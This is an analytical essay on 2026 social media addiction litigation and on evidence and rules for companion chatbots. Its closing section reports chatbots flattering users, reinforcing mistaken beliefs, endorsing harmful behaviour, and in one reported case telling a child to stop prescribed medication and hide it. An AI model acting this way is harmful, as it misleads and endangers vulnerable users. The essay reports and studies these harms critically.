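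Lanier used Meta's internal documents mainly to show what the company wanted and what it knew. In one, an employee wrote that to win over teenagers, Meta had to "bring them in as tweens". In another, Meta wrote that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. K.G.M. disputed the assumption behind his question, that users can easily stop.

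The figure on 11-year-olds is better evidence than K.G.M.'s memory in one respect, because it is based on what many children did. But it measures how often they came back, not how they felt afterward, and it doesn't identify which feature brought them back.

Other company research has come out in the wider litigation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not turn on its optional "take a break" features. That is strong evidence of negligence if Meta presented those features as a safeguard. The institute also reports that in 2023 Meta found that Instagram had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months. This finding is more shocking, but it doesn't show whether autoplay or endless scroll made anyone depressed. It is much easier to prove from internal documents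 that a company behaved badly than that it made a particular person ill.

The companies argued throughout the trial that no scientific evidence proves that social media causes mental illness. They also offered a different explanation for K.G.M.'s illness, citing medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home. Her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems.

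The therapist's silence about social media should have weakened K.G.M.'s case, but how much depends on how often therapists write such things down. Suppose a therapist would mention social media in 40 percent of cases where it contributed to the illness and in 10 percent of cases where it did not. The chance of silence is then 60 percent if social media contributed and 90 percent if it did not. A juror who was 60 percent sure that Instagram had contributed should drop to 50 percent on learning of the silence, which is not enough for K.G.M. to win. If therapists at the time hardly ever asked about social media, the silence would be almost no evidence either way.

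The evidence of abuse also does less to help the companies than it seems to. Suppose that 40 of every 100 girls with a history like K.G.M.'s would become depressed without heavy social media use and 50 would with it, and that heavy use protects nobody. The standard formula then puts the probability that heavy use caused a depressed girl's illness at (50 − 40) / 50, or 20 percent. But the formula counts only new cases, and California law also compensates people whose existing condition a defendant made worse. If heavy use caused 10 new cases and also worsened the depression of 20 of the 40 girls who would have been depressed anyway, it harmed 30 of the 50 depressed girls, or 60 percent.

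Kuhl had made a similar point in November, when TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, argued that K.G.M. was unwell before she used TikTok. Kuhl held that a jury could still find that TikTok had contributed to the harm or increased it. But researchers rarely measure how much social media worsens depression in girls who have suffered abuse, so jurors had to estimate it from K.G.M.'s case alone.

### What the jurors had to disregard

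Section 230 limited the grounds on which jurors could find the companies liable. According to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, the jury instructions barred them from holding a company liable for allowing third-party content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could hold it liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation.

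This distinction is hard to draw for autoplay. Suppose YouTube picks a video about dieting and starts it without a click. YouTube is not liable for picking the video, because that is recommending content, but it may be liable for starting it, because that is a design feature. If a girl watches such videos until one in the morning and feels worse about her body, jurors have to work out how she would have felt if she had needed to press play each time.

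MLex reported during the trial that the lawyers argued almost every day about where to draw this line. When a Meta lawyer asked about content, Lanier objected that the question "opens the door" to questions about how the companies had handled content. Kuhl overruled him. She had already ruled that Meta could tell the jury that content caused K.G.M.'s injuries. If the jury had believed that, Meta would have won, because it is not liable for the content. But the defense is unappealing because the company has to argue that what a child saw on its platform made her ill.

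The coroner in Molly Russell's case relied on the posts she had seen, which made his finding on specific causation persuasive. K.G.M.'s jurors could not base liability on posts, so they had to decide a similar question without the most direct kind of evidence.

"Substantial factor" had its usual California meaning, a contribution that is more than trivial but need not be the only cause. LAist reported that jurors had to decide whether defective design was the "direct cause" of K.G.M.'s distress, but that question was not on the verdict forms and makes the test sound stricter than it was.

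### The verdict forms

The jury of seven women and five men returned its verdict on 25 March 2026. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta asks seven questions, which the *Verdict Form* for YouTube repeats:

1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
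4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform company have given a warning or safety instructions?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions for both companies. Questions 1 and 2 cover the negligence claim, and the other five cover the failure-to-warn claim. K.G.M. needed to win only one of the two claims against a company to get damages from it.

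The jurors split 10 to 2. In California, nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case, and they need not be the same nine on every question. Federal civil verdicts normally must be unanimous, so the same split would have produced no verdict in the parallel federal cases.

The jurors didn't have to name a feature or an illness on the forms, or say whether K.G.M. was addicted. One juror could have blamed infinite scroll for her depression while another blamed autoplay for her lost sleep, and both could have answered yes to question 2. They also didn't have to say whether social media can cause depression in general. They must have thought that the platforms could cause some harm to someone like K.G.M., but the forms don't show which harm they had in mind.

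In November 2025 a federal judge stopped Colorado from making platforms display notices about social media and health. Four months later, the Los Angeles jury held two platforms liable for not warning a child. The decisions are compatible, because a company can have a right to refuse a state's wording and still owe damages if it gives no warning of its own. But a company that now wants to warn its users must decide for itself what to say about effects that scientists dispute.

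On a third form, also headed *Verdict Form*, the jurors set the compensation at $3 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. The percentages had to add up to 100, and the form had no line for TikTok, Snap or K.G.M.'s family. The 70 percent is therefore Meta's share of the responsibility divided between the two remaining defendants, not the share of her illness that Instagram caused.

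On the same form, the jurors also found that K.G.M. had proved by clear and convincing evidence that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". This higher standard applied only to the companies' conduct, not to causation. The jury added $3 million in punitive damages. AI Law Wiki (2026) gives totals of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, so the jurors also split the punitive damages 70 to 30.

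### Kuhl's refusal to overturn the verdict

In May, Meta argued that the trial evidence "repeatedly tied" K.G.M.'s problems to the content she viewed. Both companies asked Kuhl to enter judgment for them despite the verdict or order a new trial, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Kuhl refused both on 9 June.

A California judge applies a different standard to each request. To enter judgment for the companies, she has to find that no substantial evidence supports the verdict, even when she reads the record in the plaintiff's favor. When a company asks for a new trial, she may weigh the evidence herself and grant the request if she thinks the jury clearly should have decided otherwise. By refusing a new trial, Kuhl went a little further than holding that K.G.M. had some evidence.

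The judge found sufficient evidence that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harms, according to a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. She rejected the Section 230 defense because the statute does not cover the companies' design choices and because she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Instagram's features harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

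Kuhl had used similar words when she admitted the experts, drawing a mistaken inference from studies that never recorded what people looked at. The claim is easier to defend for one person. If K.G.M. lost sleep because she could not stop scrolling, what she was scrolling through hardly matters. The claim is much harder to defend for her body dysmorphia, which she linked to comparing herself with others, because she had to see their pictures to do so. The beauty filters fall somewhere in between, since Meta provided them but K.G.M. supplied the photographs.

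Meta had appealed by 10 July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube followed within days, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The California Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December.

*K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an account of the case on the law blog The Race to the Bottom, predicts that the companies will attack the evidence on causation on appeal. But appeal judges defer to a jury's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. They decide for themselves what Section 230 and the First Amendment mean, so the companies probably have a better chance with arguments based on those laws. If the companies win on Section 230, the verdict will be overturned even though no court has found that the platforms did not harm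 K.G.M.

### Does the verdict depend on unsettled science?

The jurors heard weeks of evidence about one woman and decided whether two companies had contributed to her problems. Critics object that ten people cannot have settled a question on which researchers have disagreed for years. The usual reply is that the jurors did not try to settle it. A jury can find that a driver's speeding caused a crash without deciding how many crashes speeding causes nationally.

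This reply is correct but incomplete, because specific causation depends on general causation. Speeding is known to cause crashes, but the evidence that endless scroll can make people ill is disputed. If endless scroll cannot make anyone ill, it did not make K.G.M. ill, however honest her testimony. The verdict therefore needs some support from the research.

Orben's tiny correlations and the National Academies' report concern the average teenager, but K.G.M. had to show only that the platforms can harm some people and that she was one of them. Even skeptics such as Odgers mostly dispute how large and how common the harm is, and the possibility of serious harm to a minority is much less controversial. It is less controversial still that the platforms can make a child lose sleep, and the verdict forms would have let the jurors find for K.G.M. on that basis.

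The evidence that K.G.M. belonged to the vulnerable minority is more doubtful. It came largely from her own account of her childhood, given in a lawsuit for damages. Records made at the time pointed to her family, not her phone. But children don't usually tell a therapist about the cause of a problem they haven't recognized, and the jurors watched her being cross-examined. A reasonable jury could have decided either way, and two of the twelve jurors disagreed with the verdict.

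Another criticism is that the trial left out other people its outcome could affect. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that unless platforms win broad relief on appeal, they will have to redesign their services, which will almost certainly harm communities that benefit from them. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes his complaint that those communities "didn't have any voice in the trial". He has a point, because a legislature or regulator can weigh one teenager's injury against another's friendships, but jurors in an injury case see only the injured person. Any benefit to isolated teenagers is relevant at most to whether the design was reasonable, and would not reduce K.G.M.'s damages.

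### The cases that followed

The verdict does not bind other juries. After the appeals, a later plaintiff might ask a judge to treat the companies' negligence as already decided, but she would still have to prove that it harmed her. Kuhl has let the companies contest that point thoroughly. In April she refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes, such as sexual assault, from a later trial, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). In another case that month, the companies argued that the plaintiff's own admissions undermined the claim that they had caused the harm.

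The second trial was due to begin on 27 July, with a 15-year-old boy from Florida as the plaintiff. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with him. Days before the trial, he dropped his claims against Meta, which paid him nothing. His lawyers cited the overall success of the litigation and his worries about a grueling, weeks-long trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). He had less to gain from a trial than K.G.M. did because he had already settled with three companies, though Meta can present his decision as a sign of a weak case.

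The next two plaintiffs, S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, blamed social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. A lawyer for the plaintiffs asked Kuhl to try their cases together. Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*, but Kuhl combined them. Meta's objection was reasonable, because jurors who hear two girls describe the same symptoms may treat each story as confirming the other, although neither proves what caused the other girl's illness. The two sides also disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

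No jury heard any of this evidence. K.D.B. settled with Meta during jury selection, as *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports. By 2 November both plaintiffs had settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and Snap was finalizing a settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). The terms are confidential.

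Lawyers can learn little from one verdict about how to price the remaining claims. In July the companies faced more than 3,000 individual complaints, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026), and K.G.M.'s was still the only individual case to have gone to trial by the November settlements. If a lawyer initially thought that any success rate for such plaintiffs, from 0 to 100 percent, was equally likely, then after one win in one trial she should put a 90 percent chance on the true rate being between 22 and 97 percent.

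## Suits by states and school districts

States and school districts suing over social media don't have to prove what caused any one teenager's illness, whereas K.G.M. had to convince jurors that two companies had harmed her in particular. State attorneys general have relied mainly on consumer-protection law, under which they can win by proving that a company misled its users or treated them unfairly. School districts have sued over their own costs. Both groups have obtained far more than the $6 million the Los Angeles jury awarded.

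### What each claim requires

States differ in the details, but the three main claims look roughly like this:

| | Consumer protection | Public nuisance | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | A deceptive or unfair business practice | Unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public | Failure to take reasonable care |
| **Harm** | Often none | Harm to the community | Injury to the plaintiff |
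| **Causation** | Often none, though it may affect the penalty | The company contributed substantially to the community's harm | The company's conduct was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's injury |
| **Usual remedy** | A fine for each violation, and court orders | Orders or money to reduce the harm (abatement) | Damages |

Of these claims, deception depends least on the research on mental health. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers knowingly false or misleading statements that "may" deceive someone. Suppose a company tells parents that hardly any teenagers use its app compulsively, but knows from its own surveys that many do. It has deceived them even if compulsive use never made anyone depressed.

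First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a New Mexico ruling, cites figures of this kind from an internal Meta presentation of August 2022. According to the presentation, 18.3 percent of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviors associated with problematic use, and 7.4 percent used it late at night, when most people would be losing sleep.

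Mixed research findings can still help a company accused of deception. If Meta says that studies have not shown social media to cause depression, its statement roughly matches what the National Academies committee concluded in 2023, and a state would struggle to prove it false. The state has a much stronger case over what the company measured itself and did not disclose.

Unfairness can be harder to prove. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. Consumers must also be unable to reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it. A state using this test may have to prove that a practice harmed users' health or was likely to.

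### New Mexico's $375 million verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the company had misled the public about children's safety and exposed children to sexual predators and addictive design. Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the case in two. A jury heard the claims under the Unfair Practices Act from 2 February 2026 and found against Meta on 24 March, the day before the verdict in Los Angeles.

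The jurors found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of its platforms and engaged in "unconscionable" practices. Under the Act, a practice is unconscionable if it takes grossly unfair advantage of a person's lack of knowledge, experience or capacity to that person's detriment, which doesn't have to be an illness.

The law allows a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, and the jurors imposed the maximum. They counted 37,500 violations on each of the two claims:

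37,500 × 2 × $5,000 = $375 million

The state had wanted more than $2 billion. It based that figure on 207,800 monthly teenage users, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), and 207,800 × 2 × $5,000 is about $2.08 billion. The $375 million award means the jurors counted about 18 percent of those users. Quartz reports that one juror said the jury's count was an estimate of how many teenagers may have been affected.

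The judge told jurors to count as "affected" the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The causal question was therefore whether poor disclosure led young people to use Instagram, not whether Instagram made them ill. That is very hard to answer, because nobody has measured how many teenagers would stay off Instagram if Meta were more candid. The fine would have been three times as large if the jurors had guessed 112,500.

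The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the jury decided Meta "knowingly harmed children's mental health", which probably reads too much into the verdict. The jurors had to believe that the platforms carried risks worth disclosing, but not that Instagram causes depression, had made any particular child ill, or was responsible for some of the state's mental health problems. Biedscheid had kept most of the evidence on statewide harm out of the jury phase to avoid confusing the jurors.

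### The nuisance ruling

Biedscheid did have to deal with the health evidence in the second phase, which he heard without a jury in May. New Mexico claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal category that covers harms such as polluted rivers and rowdy dance halls. The harm has to reach the public as a whole, as when pollution closes a public beach. Pollution that deprives 50 landowners of water does not automatically qualify. The state argued that the damage from Instagram and Facebook had spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

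On 6 August he ruled for the state. His most important evidence on mental health came from Zachary Ward, a health scientist who analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils together with the published research. Ward estimated that 26 percent of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. He put the figure at 20 percent for anxiety and 40 percent for disordered eating among middle school pupils.

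A figure of 26 percent would not win an injury case on its own. If 1,000 teenagers have symptoms and social media caused 260 of those cases, each teenager has only a 26 percent chance of being one of the 260. If all 1,000 sued with no other evidence, all 1,000 should lose. The biggest advantage of a nuisance claim is that the state does not have to prove specific causation, so it does not have to identify the 260. It needs to show only that they exist and that the community bears the cost.

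Ward's evidence on the remaining issue, general causation, was not especially strong. The survey found that high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 percent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. Ward adjusted for the confounders the survey recorded but could not adjust for others. The size of his estimate is plausible, since the small shifts in mood found in some experiments would produce similar percentages. But saying that students with symptoms "would not have had them without social media" is much more confident than those data support.

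Three of Meta's experts testified that the studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who considered the evidence as a whole. He also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients. That is an odd criticism, because the dispute was over population statistics. In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl had excluded a psychologist partly because treating patients did not qualify her to testify about causes in general.

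The judge added that Meta's practices would probably be a nuisance even without Ward's percentages. In his view, features that display popularity and encourage use at all hours have the "highly probable result" of increasing anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation. That is fair for sleep, but researchers have barely studied whether individual features increase depression, so he was assuming the answer.

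The ruling is better supported on sexual exploitation, where the harm to children is clear without a meta-analysis. According to an internal Meta document from June 2019, 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. Investigators described dozens of reports a month of New Mexico victims being blackmailed over nude images on Instagram.

Meta had argued for a limited remedy by comparing itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to clean up its emissions but not to shut down. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and exploitation as the pollution. He used it to explain why his ruling did not punish Meta for content, which Section 230 and the First Amendment protect. But a factory's smoke is separate from the goods it ships. If a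 girl feels worse about her body after looking at other people's pictures, the harm comes from the posts themselves, which the comparison counts as the product.

*Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that New Mexico had asked for $3.7 billion in this phase. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He rejected a proposed 15-year plan because it would have paid for harms that did not exist yet. The fund and the fine total $942 million.

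The judge also ordered five years of changes for users in New Mexico. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists limits on minors' time, a ban on overnight notifications to minors, like counts hidden by default and prominent warnings about risks. The judge did not require hard age verification, which he left to the legislature. Meta said after the jury's verdict that it would appeal. After the August ruling, it said it was confident in its record and would keep defending itself.

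### The Breathitt County schools

More than 1,000 school districts have sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in federal court, according to MediaPost's *School District Can Proceed To Trial Against Social Platforms*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers chose Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky district, for the first trial. The district claimed negligence and public nuisance.

A school district must prove a longer causal chain than an injured teenager does. It argues that defective design leads pupils to use the apps compulsively, that compulsive use causes distress and disruption, and that the school has to spend time and money dealing with both. Each added link makes the whole chain less likely. If a juror thinks each of the three links is 75 percent likely, given the ones before it, the whole chain is only 42 percent likely (0.75³).

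In February 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the companies summary judgment. She required evidence for each link in the causal chain but let jurors infer the connections between the links. On parental controls, for example, she cited figures showing that only 0.38 percent of young people's Instagram accounts used them. A school counselor described pupils who could not regulate their social media use and said that dealing with the effects took up most of her day. The judge held that a jury could infer that better controls would have reduced the pupils' use and spared the school some of the disruption.

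That last inference is weak. Low take-up may mean that Meta designed the controls badly or that few parents want them, in which case better controls would have changed little. No study of Breathitt's pupils shows which explanation is right.

The companies again objected that the evidence did not separate the features the plaintiffs could sue over from those they could not, and that it concerned "social media" in general instead of each platform. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the features open to suit needed only to be a substantial factor in the harm, and that dividing blame among the defendants was the jury's job.

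The district had one advantage over K.G.M. because much of its claim did not depend on mental illness. In a 2021 survey, 19.2 percent of Breathitt's sixth graders said they checked social media "every couple of minutes". A teacher who spends ten minutes of a lesson getting children off their phones loses that time whether or not any of the children is depressed. The judge had allowed the school districts to proceed on a theory about the impact of compulsive use itself, so Breathitt could rely on this much less disputed kind of harm.

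Breathitt valued the staff time it lost over the years covered by its claim at $2.2 million to $3.0 million in total. Its annual budget in those years was about $20 million to $25 million. The estimate relied partly on a survey that asked teachers how many minutes a day they had lost to social media at various times since 2014, which few people could recall accurately. The district's out-of-pocket costs were much smaller: $62,330 for phone holders, monitoring software and educational programs, and $2,183 for damage from a TikTok challenge.

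The district also wanted the cost of a 15-year plan to help its pupils. Gonzalez Rogers let it seek that money as future damages. She did not let it seek a court-ordered abatement plan as an alternative, because that would have given the district two chances at the same money. It could still ask for an order changing the companies' conduct.

The trial was due to start on 12 June, Mondaq reports, but the companies settled in May for a total of about $27 million, roughly nine times the highest estimate of the district's past losses. Part of the difference must reflect the 15-year plan, and the companies probably also paid more to avoid a first verdict that a thousand other districts could cite. Paying every district as much would cost more than $27 billion. The next school district trial is set for January 2027.

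### The states' trial and the $17 billion settlement

A much larger case reached trial in the same federal court on 18 August 2026. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of designing its platforms to addict children, hiding the danger, and breaking a federal privacy law by collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that the trial would first cover the consumer-protection claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey and the privacy claims of all 29 states. Eight jurors would advise Gonzalez Rogers, who would decide the case herself.

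She never had to make it, because on 26 August the attorneys general announced that Meta would pay about $17 billion to settle with 47 states. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying the evening before, and Mark Zuckerberg had not yet appeared.

Reports give both 29 and 47 as the number of states because some count the states that sued Meta together and others count those in the settlement. Twenty-nine states sued together in 2023, and nine attorneys general sued separately in their own states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). At least nine of the 47 states must therefore have joined the settlement without belonging to either group. The settlement also includes the District of Columbia and some territories, and pays up to $17.1 billion, according to *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States,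 2026). That maximum is about a month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025.

Meta agreed to a "hard cap" on daily use by children, enforced pauses, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks, better parental controls, and limits on like counts and on content about eating disorders and self-harm. It does not appear to have admitted that its platforms harmed anyone or that it deceived the public. A day earlier, Mosseri had testified in defense of the company's record on child safety.

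The states could not have obtained some of these changes by other means. Federal judges had blocked California's rules on like counts and school-day notifications on First Amendment grounds, and Gonzalez Rogers had held that school districts could not sue over a lack of default time limits. But a company can agree to restrictions that a legislature may not impose, and California now has the like-count and notification restrictions from Meta, though not from TikTok or Snap. In New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta to hide like counts over its objection, so the company can still raise the First Amendment on appeal.

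### What a settlement can tell us

The size of the $17 billion settlement doesn't show how strong the evidence was. A company should be willing to pay that much to avoid a trial if it sees a 20 percent chance of losing $85 billion or an 85 percent chance of losing $20 billion. The amount doesn't indicate which of these Meta believed, and it also includes the value of keeping Zuckerberg off the witness stand.

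Knowing how likely Meta thought it was to lose would tell us little about whether social media harms mental health. Meta could have lost the privacy claims even if Instagram had made teenagers happier, and it could have lost the deception claims because of a few internal surveys. So the settlement is good evidence that Meta considered its legal position dangerous, but very weak evidence that social media causes depression.

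The product changes might eventually be more informative than the money, because Meta is about to alter several features for millions of teenagers. If it introduces the changes on different dates, or only in the states that settled, researchers could compare teenagers with and without them, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges with and without Facebook. If Meta makes all the changes everywhere on the same day, researchers will find it much harder to learn which ones mattered, if any.

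Lawyers often compare these cases with those over tobacco and opioids, but the causal evidence there was far stronger. Doll and Hill found that smokers had ten times the risk of lung cancer, which gives a 90 percent probability that smoking caused a given smoker's cancer. Ward's figure for social media and depression is 26 percent. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Nobody seriously disputed that opioids can cause addiction and fatal overdoses, and a blood test can often identify the drug that killed someone. The opioid companies argued mainly about who was responsible, and they sometimes won despite the strong causal evidence. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson because it thought public nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Meta can make a similar argument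 in New Mexico, although Biedscheid has already held that a nuisance need not have any connection to land.

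## Evidence and rules on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI built their products around such relationships, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Arkansas passed its parental-consent law for social media in 2023, more than 16 years after Facebook opened to the public. New York and California regulated companion chatbots within three years of ChatGPT's release, when legislators had far less research to consult and almost none of it was about children.

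### A trial of 981 adults

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Participants, who were about 40 years old on average, agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which differed in how they talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. Participants either typed, spoke to a ChatGPT with a neutral voice or spoke to one with a more expressive "engaging" voice, and they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

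By the end of the study, participants were, on average, slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less with other people. Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because all nine groups used it. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible explanations.

The comparisons between groups are more informative because participants were randomly assigned. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that the team preregistered its questions about voice and subject. At the end, people who spoke to the chatbot were a little less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. Those who discussed personal matters were a little lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own subjects. The differences in loneliness were under 0.1 standard deviations.

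These comparisons adjust for how long people talked, so they exclude any harm an engaging voice may have caused by keeping people talking longer. People with that voice talked for about 6.2 minutes a day, 42 percent longer than those who typed.

In the trial's most worrying result, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so the result does not simply mean that lonely people talk to chatbots more. But they did not assign how much each person used ChatGPT, so something else could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. A man whose wife leaves him in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and his data would look the same as if ChatGPT had made him lonelier. To find out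 whether heavy use causes these problems, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for longer, or take it away from some heavy users, as the deactivation trials did with Facebook.

Participants also used ChatGPT very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, and about 70 percent had never tried a companion chatbot. Four weeks of such light use is poor evidence of how chatbots affect a 14-year-old who talks to the same character for three hours every night.

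### Comfort now, less company later

Several experiments have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes work in which an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using an ordinary AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

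Trials that give some people no companion are more useful for judging whether companions do harm. In a six-week study that the review cites, a wellness-oriented companion improved college students' well-being compared with students who did not get it. In a 2025 trial of 183 people, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had some use a companion and others play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the companion made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships.

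Research on sustained use is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being and attributes the link to reduced contact with other people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that people with small offline social networks are more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, and that such use is associated with lower well-being. People with few offline relationships might well have been unhappy without the chatbot.

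The two sets of findings are compatible. A lonely student may feel better after an evening with a chatbot and, partly for that reason, turn down an invitation the next day. According to another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, dependency and the loss of human contact are documented for some groups of users, but nobody has yet measured them as causal effects on the whole population.

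These experiments include almost no children, and most of the figures on children measure use rather than whether it helped or harmed them. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that roughly half of American teenagers have used companion chatbots and 11 percent use them daily. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers, 12 percent had used one for emotional or mental health support.

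### Delusions, suicide and OpenAI's own figures

Psychiatrists have described patients who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, such as a belief that they had made a scientific breakthrough or were talking to the dead. The Assembly committee's analysis mentions a San Francisco psychiatrist who had treated 15 such patients. Experts quoted in the press do not claim that chatbots cause psychosis. Psychotic illness often begins in early adulthood, when many people use chatbots, so some patients would have had long conversations with one before falling ill even if chatbots did not contribute to the illness.

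However, researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London describe a plausible mechanism, a loop in which a chatbot agrees with a mistaken belief, the user becomes more confident, and the chatbot adapts to the more confident user. Experiments support the first two steps. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering AI made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, though these effects are much milder than psychosis.

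In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates from its own data. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These numbers are alarming, but without a comparison group they are not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In American government surveys, roughly 1.5 percent of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. If such a crisis lasts five weeks on average, about 0.14 percent of adults are in crisis in any given week (1.5 × 5/52), which is close to OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent. The five weeks is a guess, ChatGPT's users are not all American adults, and many people would never tell a chatbot about their plans. Still, a figure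 like OpenAI's could arise if ChatGPT had no effect, or if it pushed some users toward suicide and talked others out of it.

Detection errors matter too when the condition is rare. Suppose 0.1 percent of users are planning suicide, and OpenAI's software detects 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else. OpenAI would then report that 0.15 percent of users were planning suicide, when almost half of those flagged would not be.

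The figures are much better evidence of how many people depend on the quality of ChatGPT's answers. If it responded well to 99 percent of those 1.2 million people, it would still respond badly to 12,000 every week. A company with these figures would have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable. OpenAI could test what its chatbot causes by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing how often each group later shows signs of crisis.

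### What moved lawmakers

Legislators acted mainly on individual deaths, parents' accounts and their own regrets about social media. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), another bill analysis, acknowledges that the full effects of children turning to AI instead of people "are unknown". Both California analyses quote a letter in which more than 40 attorneys general relay parents' reports, including one that a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide it.

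Anecdotes are reasonable evidence about the worst conversations, because a transcript records exactly what a chatbot told a child. We don't need a survey to know that a chatbot should not encourage a 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts. But transcripts from a few terrible cases are weak evidence of whether companion chatbots make ordinary teenagers lonelier, and several of the new rules also address loneliness.

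| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main trigger | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Deaths and parents' testimony | An injured user: a breach and an injury resulting from it |
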